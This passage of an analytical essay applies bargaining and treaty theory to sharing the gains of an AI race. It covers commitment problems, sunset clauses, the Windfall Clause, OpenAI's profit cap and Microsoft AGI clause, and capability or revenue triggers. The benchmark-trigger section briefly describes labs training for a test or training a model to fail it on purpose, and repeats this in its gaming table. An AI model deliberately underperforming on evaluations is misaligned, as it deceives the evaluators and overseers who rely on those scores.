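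Hart and Moore were mainly concerned with how people act before a renegotiation. A party that expects the other to capture part of the return on an investment will invest less. Slowing AI research to comply with a deal is an investment of this kind, because the side that slows down most will have the weakest position when the terms are renegotiated. If the two sides expect to negotiate a new equal split of the surplus, one extra percentage point of winning probability is worth about 9 units to a side at even odds and about 300 to a side that already has a 95 percent chance. Sharing the prize would therefore do less to calm the race as one side pulled ahead.

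### Why the leader's promises stop working

Before the lead becomes decisive, the stronger side may sincerely try to reassure its rival and still fail. Robert Powell explained why in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A state that is quickly growing stronger will be able to demand better terms later, whatever it promises now. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, even though fighting is destructive.

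In Powell's account, bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the shift outweighs what the two sides would save by avoiding war. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Powell's, that two states divide an income every year and value each year's income 5 percent less than the previous year's. A war would destroy a tenth of all their income from then on, and the winner would keep the rest. The rising state has an even chance of winning a war this year. If its chance will be above about 64 percent from next year onwards, the other state does better by fighting now, even if the rising state offers it this year's entire income. The same rise spread over several years need not lead to war, because the rising state can make a concession each year to cover the other state's loss from that year's shift.

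AI could shift power faster than economic or military growth does. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of a proposed AI treaty, quotes the essay *Freeing Thucydides* on this problem. The essay describes a rising state that "cannot bind its future self" and suggests that powerful AI systems could eventually enforce its promises. The reviewer adds that AI enforcement would still be weak at the start of a treaty, when the two sides would have the least reason to trust each other.

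The danger of an attack also limits what a leader can demand. Suppose China could be certain of restoring even odds, with no downside, by sabotaging American data centres before the lead became decisive. Sabotage would then be worth as much to China as 100 guaranteed units. China would accept 3,690 units, or even 1,846, but it would attack rather than accept the 1.6 units that a ruthless leader would leave it. A leader that can finish the race before its rival can react does not face this limit.

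### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

An agreement can also fail because its penalties harm the party that imposes them. Two 1989 papers, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* by Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin and *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games* by Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, give a basic test for this problem. An agreement sets a plan for what the parties will do after each possible event, including cheating. It fails the test if one of these plans would leave both parties worse off than another plan in the same agreement, because they would then agree to switch.

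Suppose two rivals each earn 3 units a year if both share and 1 if both race. If only one shares, it earns nothing and the other earns 4. They could agree to share, and to race forever if either cheats. This threat deters cheating if both believe it. But after one has cheated, both would do better by forgiving it and going back to 3 units each, and a rival that foresees this will not believe the threat.

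A better agreement makes the cheat share alone for one year, after which both share again. The victim earns 4 units in that year, so it has no wish to skip the punishment. The cheat earns nothing, but it will accept this if refusing would only postpone its punishment and if it values next year's earnings at least a third as much as this year's. (This example is a standard illustration and does not come from either paper.)

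This remedy works only while the cheat still needs its rival, and a side about to win for good does not. The parties could instead appoint an enforcer that does not depend on future cooperation, but they can bargain away its penalties too. If an enforcement device is about to destroy 5,000 units of the winner's gains, both sides can benefit by switching it off and dividing what they save. If the device would instead transfer the 5,000 units to the loser, there would be no joint gain to bargain over, because waiving the penalty would take as much from the loser as it saved the winner.

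### Fixed terms and review dates

The parties can schedule renegotiation rather than try to prevent it. An end date makes a deal less frightening to sign, particularly for a government that doubts its own judgement. Forethought points out that officials may not know how their country's values will change, or may not fully trust the AI systems advising them. It cites the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. Forethought thinks allowing for a review may have made the treaty possible.

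The disadvantage is that the second negotiation takes place when the parties know much more about who is ahead. Suppose an even split applies only to gains that arrive before the deal expires, and each side can keep what it has received. When the deal expires, one side has a 95 percent chance of winning everything that remains, and the two halve the surplus from a new deal. The table shows how the value of such a deal depends on how much of the prize arrives in time. (The calculation uses Forethought's total and its logarithmic utility, but it is not in the paper.)

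| Part of the prize that arrives before expiry | Leader's total | Other side's total | Worth to each side at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,154 | 1,846 | 3,880 |
| 10% | 8,810 | 1,190 | 3,238 |
| 25% | 8,281 | 1,719 | 3,773 |
| 50% | 7,229 | 2,771 | 4,476 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

A deal that expires after only a small part of the gains has arrived can be worth less than one that expires before any arrive. If 10 percent of the prize has arrived by expiry, the leader has already secured 500 units and is less afraid of losing the rest. It then needs about 8,200 units in total to give up the race, instead of 6,310. The deal has to last long enough to cover a good part of the gains, and nobody can reliably choose that length without knowing when AI will become decisive.

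An approaching end date also gives both sides a reason to race for a stronger position, and Forethought warns that the original deal might then collapse before it expires. Something similar happened to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Any signatory could end it on or after the last day of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan wanted parity and gave notice in December 1934. Its navy had already begun designing the Yamato-class battleships, which were far bigger than the treaty allowed.

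Governments could reduce this danger by extending the deal long before it expires, while each side still has a similar chance of leading. If they renewed a 20-year deal every year, a side that pulled ahead could stop renewing, but its rival would have at least 19 years' warning before the deal ended. Long notice periods work the same way. Neither protects a rival against an advantage that becomes decisive before the deal ends.

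### Two promises that AI companies loosened

AI companies have already revised promises they made when the stakes were lower. The promise closest to sharing the gains from AI was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a company in 2019 to raise money for computing power and staff. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, a limit that would matter only if the company became enormously profitable. Everything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

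OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits when it restructured in October 2025. In May of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the cap made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many great AGI companies. In December 2024, the company had said that investors providing capital on the scale it needed wanted conventional shares. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the new company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

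The new terms give the nonprofit more if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much less in the extreme outcome for which OpenAI had designed the cap. Suppose, to simplify, that under the old terms investors were entitled to the first $1 trillion of profit and the nonprofit to the rest. A 26 percent share would then give the nonprofit more than before if total profit came to less than about $1.35 trillion. If profit reached $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion, before counting any extra shares.

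Altman's argument about competition is a weak reason for the change. If many companies share the market, profits are unlikely to reach the cap, so keeping it should cost investors little. OpenAI's need for capital is a better explanation, because its investors could take their money elsewhere and so could ask for better terms. The public, which the nonprofit exists to benefit, took no part in the negotiations, although the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and let it proceed.

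Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 included a promise about the speed of development rather than money. It committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The second version, in October 2024, allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

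No rival had promised anything in return for Anthropic's pledge, so nobody else had to consent when the company changed it. Anthropic's argument for the change also supports a joint commitment, under which a company that slowed down would not be alone. But the revised policy works in the opposite way to an early sharing deal, which companies would make before anyone knew who would lead. The policy makes restraint depend on being well ahead, when a company least needs a bargain with its rivals.

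Companies can come under pressure to change an early promise well before any of them has a decisive advantage. OpenAI wanted more capital, and Anthropic feared falling behind. Neither company had won, so these cases don't show how a winner would behave.

### A treaty whose authors expect trouble

*AI 2040*, the most detailed plan for an agreement between the United States and China, prepares for the agreement's possible collapse. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project released it in July 2026 as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the plan, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and require companies to publish their AI research, which allows dozens of firms around the world to catch up with the leaders. They also make each side's new computing power vulnerable to destruction if the deal ends. *AI 2040* is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction.

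Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the authors' own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent, and that individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening at all. The 48 percent risk works out to about 6 percent a year if it is constant over the decade.

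A deal with those prospects could still be worth signing, like a promise that the winner is only 50 percent likely to keep. If a deal that survives gives each side half the prize and one that fails returns both to an even gamble, a 52 percent chance of survival makes it worth about 765 guaranteed units to each side. (*AI 2040* does not promise equal shares of a prize, so this is only a rough translation.)

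Plan A aims to accomplish as much as possible before the agreement fails. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026), who helped write the scenario, considers collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly. He notes that the START and New START treaties lasted for decades, but Russia and the United States stopped applying New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also worries that one side could have hidden computing power. Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. He concludes that the two sides should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

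The risk of collapse is also why *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* favors Plan A over a complete halt in AI development. It says that even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another dangerous race. Plan A lets AI advance slowly and uses it for safety research, so that a later race would at least start from a better understanding of how to control AI.

But a collapse of the deal could become more dangerous as the world builds more chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software while the number of chips keeps growing, to about 100 times as many by 2033 and 100 times as many again by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, every tenfold increase in compute makes an AI takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033,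 and might last less than a day if it broke down in 2040. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that speed is the main danger, because the world would also know more about controlling AI by then.

In the running example, the added danger would have to be very large to make the deal not worth signing. Signing would be better than even a race with no risk of catastrophe, unless a collapse had at least a 92 percent chance of leaving both sides with 1 unit. That threshold applies only if a catastrophe is no worse than defeat. A government that considered human extinction far worse than losing to a rival would tolerate much less risk.

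Plan A proposes to address this danger through mutually assured compute destruction, as Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, but China would destroy the centres first. The United States would likewise destroy its centres in Mongolia before China could seize them.

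This arrangement partly overcomes the problem of punishments that hurt both sides. A government about to lose its chips to a rival has its own reason to destroy them. But both governments would still prefer to keep their chips, so the threat of destruction may lead them to spare the data centres and agree on new terms. The side that depended less on AI would have more bargaining power in that renegotiation. A critic of the plan imagines China triggering the destruction deliberately because its economy relies less on AI chips than America's does. Friedman fears that vulnerable data centres would tempt governments to seize or sabotage them first, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

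The same critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn continuously on the job. American regulators think it is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures are supposed to produce different results than a contest of strength would.

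If governments settle every dispute case by case, they will renegotiate the deal continually, and its terms will follow the balance of power. One of the plan's authors replied that case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation and invited the critic to propose something better. The author also thought the side falling behind would want a deal more than the leader would. That is true, but it also makes that side easier to push into worse terms.

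Friedman's main objection is that inspectors can show whether a government has kept its promises but can't give it a reason to keep them as power shifts. He also thinks the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones the United States is most likely to reject. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, concessions that either side could reverse, independent dispute settlement and notice periods before withdrawal. The governments could more easily survive the failure of such a treaty. But if they left the division of the largest gains until later, they would negotiate it when they were much surer who would win.

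The plan has a similar difficulty with robots. Its governments cap the growth of robot production to stop either country's economy from growing much larger than the other's. Alexander calculates that if the two economies started level, and the American one grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese one by 100 percent, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. Limits per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while limits based on existing numbers would preserve it, and the United States would object. The reviewer would leave the cap out of the original deal and negotiate it a year or two later. That might make the first treaty easier to sign, but because China already leads in robots, both governments would know which of them a formula favoured when they chose it.

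## Terms tied to capability or revenue milestones

Parties can avoid some renegotiation by agreeing in advance how the terms of a deal will change. A contingent contract does this by specifying a later event, how the parties will check whether it has happened, and what changes if it has. For example, a laboratory might agree that once its yearly revenue passes $500 billion, it will pay a rival a tenth of its profits. An accounting firm that both trust would confirm the revenue figure.

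### Turning a disagreement into a deal

Contingent contracts are common when companies are sold. If the seller expects rapid growth and the buyer doubts it, the buyer can pay less now and promise more if sales reach a target. The seller expects to receive the second payment and the buyer expects not to owe it, so both like the terms. Economists often explain such contracts as a way to make people work harder. Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *Speculative Contracts*, propose viewing them instead as bets between parties with different beliefs.

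AI rivals could bet in the same way. When the United States and China are each 95 percent sure of winning, no fixed split of the prize satisfies both. But both would sign a contract that gives 95 percent of the prize to whichever side leads, because each expects to be that side. The table shows what each side thinks its options are worth, in guaranteed units. (It applies Forethought's logarithmic payoffs to a contract that its paper does not consider.)

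| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Racing | Even split | Winner keeps a share equal to that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 631 | 5,000 | 5,429 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 5,000 | 7,225 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 5,000 | 8,200 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 5,000 | 9,455 |

Overconfident rivals who bet like this insure themselves less than they need to. If the odds are really even, a contract that leaves the loser 5 percent is worth about 2,180 units to each side. That is less than half the value of an even split but still 22 times the value of no deal. The contract also leaves a gap of 9,000 units between winning and losing, so it does little to slow the race.

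The event can also come before the race ends. In an earlier example, each government was 90 percent sure of doing well in a public test next month, and each preferred to wait for the result. They could instead sign today and promise 6,989 units to whichever side does better and 3,011 to the other. These are the terms they would have reached after the test, so neither gains by waiting.

Eliaz and Spiegler also interpret a menu of contracts as one party's attempt to learn what the other believes. China could offer the United States a choice between equal shares and a contract that gives the winner 90 percent. With logarithmic utility, the United States would prefer the 90 percent contract only if it put its own chance of winning above about 73 percent. Even then, it might choose equal shares to hide its confidence.

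### The Windfall Clause

The best-known contingent contract proposed for AI profits is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set out in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would promise, before it had a serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate part of them for the benefit of humanity. The promise works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. The slices depend on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

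| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Portion of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.41 trillion (about $24 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

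The rates are low until a company's profit is very large. If world output is $120 trillion, roughly its present size, a company with a $1 trillion profit would owe $8.8 billion, or less than 1 percent of that profit. A company whose profit equalled world output would owe about 47 percent. Two rivals could use the same schedule to pay each other instead of humanity at large. If the prize in the running example were equal to world output, the winner would owe the loser 4,681 of the 10,000 units, nearly an even split.

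AI companies are still well short of the first threshold, about $120 billion in yearly profit. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026), and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Both figures are revenue, but the clause counts profit. If OpenAI kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need about $480 billion in yearly revenue to reach the threshold, almost seven times the reported figure. A company with a large older business might reach it without any breakthrough in AI, so a contract would also have to specify which profits count.

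O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise is cheap while a windfall is unlikely. They suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, after which it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting by about 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million in 2010 dollars. A rate of exactly 10 percent gives about $1 billion. Both figures are comparable to large-scale corporate giving. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year.

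The cost rises steeply as a windfall comes closer. If the company instead waited until it had a 10 percent chance of the same profits, starting in five years, the expected cost would be about $330 billion by the same method, though this case is not in the paper. A board that would have approved the promise in 2019 could hardly approve it at that cost.

The low initial cost also makes the promise easier to reconcile with directors' duties to shareholders. American courts generally defer to directors' judgement about donations, and they assess a decision by what the directors knew at the time. The paper compares the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. The options were worth little when Facebook granted them, but they later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay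 for the head of such a small company.

Governments could tax a windfall instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. But a clause needs only the consent of individual companies and can send money across borders more easily than most taxes. A company might still evade the clause by exploiting loopholes or shifting its profits on paper, and O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting can solve only part of this problem.

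### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI included a term tied to an AI milestone. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

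That definition does not specify which work counts, how to measure performance or how many jobs make up "most". TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the clause as a rather vague trigger that only OpenAI could invoke. OpenAI could therefore decide when its largest investor lost access to its technology.

The two companies later chose something easier to measure. In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors. Because OpenAI capped those investors' returns at the time, the total was a fixed sum of about $100 billion. The companies would still have had to forecast profits, because the test depended on what the systems *could* earn. The test also had little to do with intelligence. A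 company could earn $100 billion over many years from ordinary software, and a far more capable system might earn nothing because its owner had not yet released it.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that, under a new contract, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The contract also made less depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Revenue-sharing would still stop at AGI.

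The clause disappeared altogether on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell through any cloud company. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but Microsoft had already given up exclusivity in April.

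*OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. The immediate reason for the talks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon and Microsoft was concerned that this might breach their contract.

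In seven years, the companies moved from relying on one party's judgement to a profit test, then a panel, and finally fixed dates. They struggled partly because the clause would have cut off Microsoft's access just as the technology became most valuable, so each company had a strong interest in a different answer about whether AGI had arrived. An early sharing deal starts payments at the milestone, but it creates the same conflict because the leader would want the milestone to come late and its rival would want it to come early.

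### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter also promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

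A promise like this could end a dangerous race at the point where the leader was most tempted to skimp on safety. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough, careful enough and committed to the right values, and no rival has signed anything that would let it demand OpenAI's help. The suggested probability is also a forecast, and experts' forecasts differ widely. Even within the AI Futures Project, some forecasters put the chance that AI will match top human experts before 2028 above 50% and others put it below, and their estimates are not about any particular laboratory.

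The promise also offers OpenAI no insurance, because OpenAI would give up its own chance of winning and receive nothing specific in return. A contingent contract could address this by promising a fixed share of the leader's gains to any laboratory that stopped racing and helped the leader.

### Benchmark scores as triggers

The same model can get two very different scores on one benchmark, even though a score looks more precise than a declaration of AGI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two results for one model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to a model and passes back its moves. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the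 model's context, the information it can draw on as it works. Only the second result would have triggered a contract that promised payment at 90 percent.

The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies, while the higher one may better show what a customer can get the model to do. Two rivals could agree in advance on which harness counts, but they would find it harder to foresee every later dispute of this kind, particularly when new models work in ways the drafters did not expect.

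METR's time horizon has a similar problem. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR published three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but did not consider them robust. It also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A contract that set the trigger at a month of human work would therefore use a milestone that METR could not yet measure reliably.

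Mathematics offers clearer answers, but a test can stop being useful before the contract ends. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. A contract signed at the launch with a trigger of 90 percent would have come due within 14 months, though the trigger might have seemed distant at signing. Epoch had also found errors across FrontierMath and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores come from different sets.

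Laboratories also have incentives to manipulate the test scores used as milestones. A laboratory that earns a larger share by reaching a score can train its model on similar problems, which raises the score more than the underlying ability. If reaching the score means the laboratory must pay, it can keep its best model away from the test or train it to fail. Keeping the questions secret would make it harder to train for the test, but an evaluator could catch deliberate underperformance only with access to unreleased models.

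Benchmarks may work better for triggering small changes than large ones. A high score could lead to an inspection or a new round of talks, where a false alarm would do little harm. But if a high score transferred thousands of units from one government to another, both would have strong reason to dispute how the test should be run.

### Revenue and compute as triggers

Revenue is easier to verify because auditors and tax authorities already examine it, and a company cannot raise it much by training for a test. But it arrives later than capability. A laboratory could delay releasing a decisive model and use it to speed up its own research, and its accounts would show only higher costs. Even after release, it could spend the income on more chips and report no profit, or sell its services cheaply to another company with the same owners. A government that used AI to gain military power might never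 record any revenue.

The form of the payment affects how tempted a company is to keep its profit below a threshold. If a company had to give up 20 percent of its whole profit once that profit passed $1.2 trillion, one extra dollar would cost it $240 billion, so it would try to stay just below that amount. Under the Windfall Clause, an extra dollar of profit never costs a company more than 50 cents. O'Keefe and colleagues also want companies to owe small sums well before they earn a true windfall, partly to test whether the clause works.

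Gradual payments also protect the loser better when the winner cheats. If two rivals promise each other half the prize but the winner always hides half of its gains, the loser still gets 2,500 units. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, the deal is then worth about 4,330 units to each side, compared with 5,000 if nobody cheats. Suppose instead that the winner hides nothing, but there is a 10 percent chance that the single event that triggers payment never occurs. The deal is then worth only about 3,380, because the loser sometimes receives nothing. (Both figures use Forethought's payoffs but are not in its paper.)

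Compute gives an earlier warning because a laboratory needs chips before it can train a model. The October 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI used compute this way. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but it had to stay within compute limits if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before an official declaration. The companies set those limits well above the size of existing training systems.

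Inspectors can count chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But better methods let a laboratory do more with the same chips, so any fixed limit permits more powerful AI over time. A compute trigger would also have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in training compute. And a laboratory can use a great deal of compute without gaining any lead.

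| Trigger | Who could check it | How a party could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own declaration | Nobody outside the company | Declare early or never |
| Verdict of an expert panel | Experts with access to internal models | Withhold evidence, or fight over who sits on the panel |
| Benchmark score | The organisation that runs the test | Train for the test, fail it on purpose, or keep the model away from it |
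| Revenue or profit | Auditors and tax authorities | Delay release, shift profits, or use the AI internally |
| Compute | Inspectors in data centres | Hide chips, or split one project into several |
| Fixed date | Anyone | Race to be ahead when the date arrives |

A contract could use compute to determine when inspections begin, since compute rises early, and profit to determine how much the winner pays. This arrangement would suit laboratories better than states, because states would also have to put a value on gains in power that never appear as profit.

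### What treaties do about uncertainty

Governments rarely know how an agreement will turn out, and many limit how long it lasts. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019), she reports that more than half have a limited term, and that 60 percent concern matters where shocks or inexperience make the consequences highly uncertain.

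*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) finds in statistical tests that states use limited terms more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more averse to risk, and less when doing so is more burdensome. A limited term is a form of insurance because a state that does badly under an agreement can seek a better deal later.

Koremenos's clearest example of a deal that survived a change in bargaining power is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted room to expand. They could all accept the quotas because the agreement would expire, and governments changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. Koremenos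 concludes that a series of short agreements can sustain cooperation longer than a permanent one would.

The parties to an AI deal would also be uncertain about who will gain, but they may not have the same chance to adjust. Brazil lost about a fifth of its share over 21 years but remained a major exporter, so it still had reason to sign again. If AI gives one side a decisive strategic advantage, that side would not need a second agreement. The coffee agreements are therefore a better model for laboratories that expect to keep overtaking one another than for states that expect one of them to win permanently.

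In Koremenos's earlier model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states gain from renegotiating if they learn from experience how an agreement divides the benefits. They gain less if the results are noisy, varying for reasons unrelated to the agreement. She finds that the model fits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members extended it indefinitely after an initial term of 25 years. Rankings of AI models are very noisy, so laboratories that revised their shares every few months would mostly be responding to chance.

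States can also leave a treaty early if its terms allow it. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, likens exit clauses to insurance policies because they make governments more willing to join and to accept demanding obligations. But if leaving is too easy, states will leave or threaten to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and others will invest less in the agreement. States may refuse to sign or break the treaty if leaving is too hard. In a study of 142 treaties that Helfer cites, 60 percent had exit clauses, most often requiring six or twelve months' notice.

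The lead in AI passes between laboratories every 12 weeks or so, so it could change hands twice in the six months before a withdrawal took effect. Some treaties allow exit only after a particular event, and an AI deal could use a milestone in the same way, for example by letting a party leave only if inspectors found a hidden data centre. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends. A similar clause would oblige a winner that left an AI deal to keep sharing gains from systems it had built while the deal was in force, as long as someone could still make it pay.

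## Treaties and pools agreed before the winners were known

Governments have agreed to share the minerals of the deep seabed, the Moon and Antarctica before anyone could extract them, and Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Scholars of treaties expected such early agreements to be fairer and easier to reach than later ones.

### The veil of uncertainty

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan coined the term "veil of uncertainty" in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Unlike people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who don't know their own place in society, people behind the veil of uncertainty know who they are. But they find it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time, as the political scientist Oran Young explains in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991). For example, a farmer voting on a rule for sharing water during droughts may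 know his land perfectly. If he can't tell whether he will more often be short of water or have some to spare, he has reason to choose a rule he could accept either way.

Young had applied the idea to treaties in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), a study of why states manage to set up joint arrangements for some cross-border problems but not for seemingly similar ones. In his model of institutional bargaining, every party has to consent, and nobody knows all the possible deals or how each would affect them. Negotiators in that position have less reason to fight over shares and more reason to look for terms they can all accept.

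*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) makes a similar argument with a model of three countries negotiating a pollution treaty. Countries form coalitions more easily when they are alike, and they are more alike before they learn how much each will gain. Better science could therefore do harm if it arrived before the talks.

A later paper by Finus and Pintassilgo, also called *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, sets out a version that allows a worked example. Each country gains 1, 2 or 3 for every unit of pollution that any country cuts, and no two countries have the same number. Cutting *y* units costs a country *y*²/2. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself.

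Suppose the countries negotiate before they know how much each will gain per unit, so each expects to gain 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one country stayed out, it would cut 2 units and the two members would cut 4 each, so it would expect 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. Staying out brings no advantage, and the model assumes that an indifferent country joins.

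The next table shows the payoffs if the countries negotiate after they know their numbers. (All these payoffs follow from the paper's formulas, but it does not print them.)

| Country's gain per unit | Payoff if all three join | Payoff if this country alone stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |

The country that gains least now stays out. A treaty between the other two also fails, because the country with a gain of 2 would get 9.5 from it and 10 with no treaty. All three act alone, and their average payoff is about 9.7 instead of 18.

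The governments in this model are risk-neutral, so the result doesn't depend on insurance. Ignorance helps them because it makes them alike, which gives states a reason to sign early even if they don't mind risk. But the result is fragile. If payments between countries are allowed, the one that gains 3 can pay the reluctant one to return, since a full treaty yields 54 in total and the three need only 51 to match what each could get by staying out. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with such payments, differences between countries can even be an advantage. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, extended the model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

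In the model, countries also cannot leave after they have signed and learned their gains. A country that discovered its gain was only 1 would want to leave a treaty that gave it nothing.

Experience with fisheries suggests that uncertainty can make bargaining harder. After coastal states took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of their shores, each had to divide fishing rights among its own fishermen. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* (2002) compares Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada, and argues that high uncertainty in the early years made their disputes over shares worse. It acknowledges that uncertainty may work differently when people found a constitution than when they already belong to rival groups, and two AI powers are more like rival groups.

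### The deep seabed

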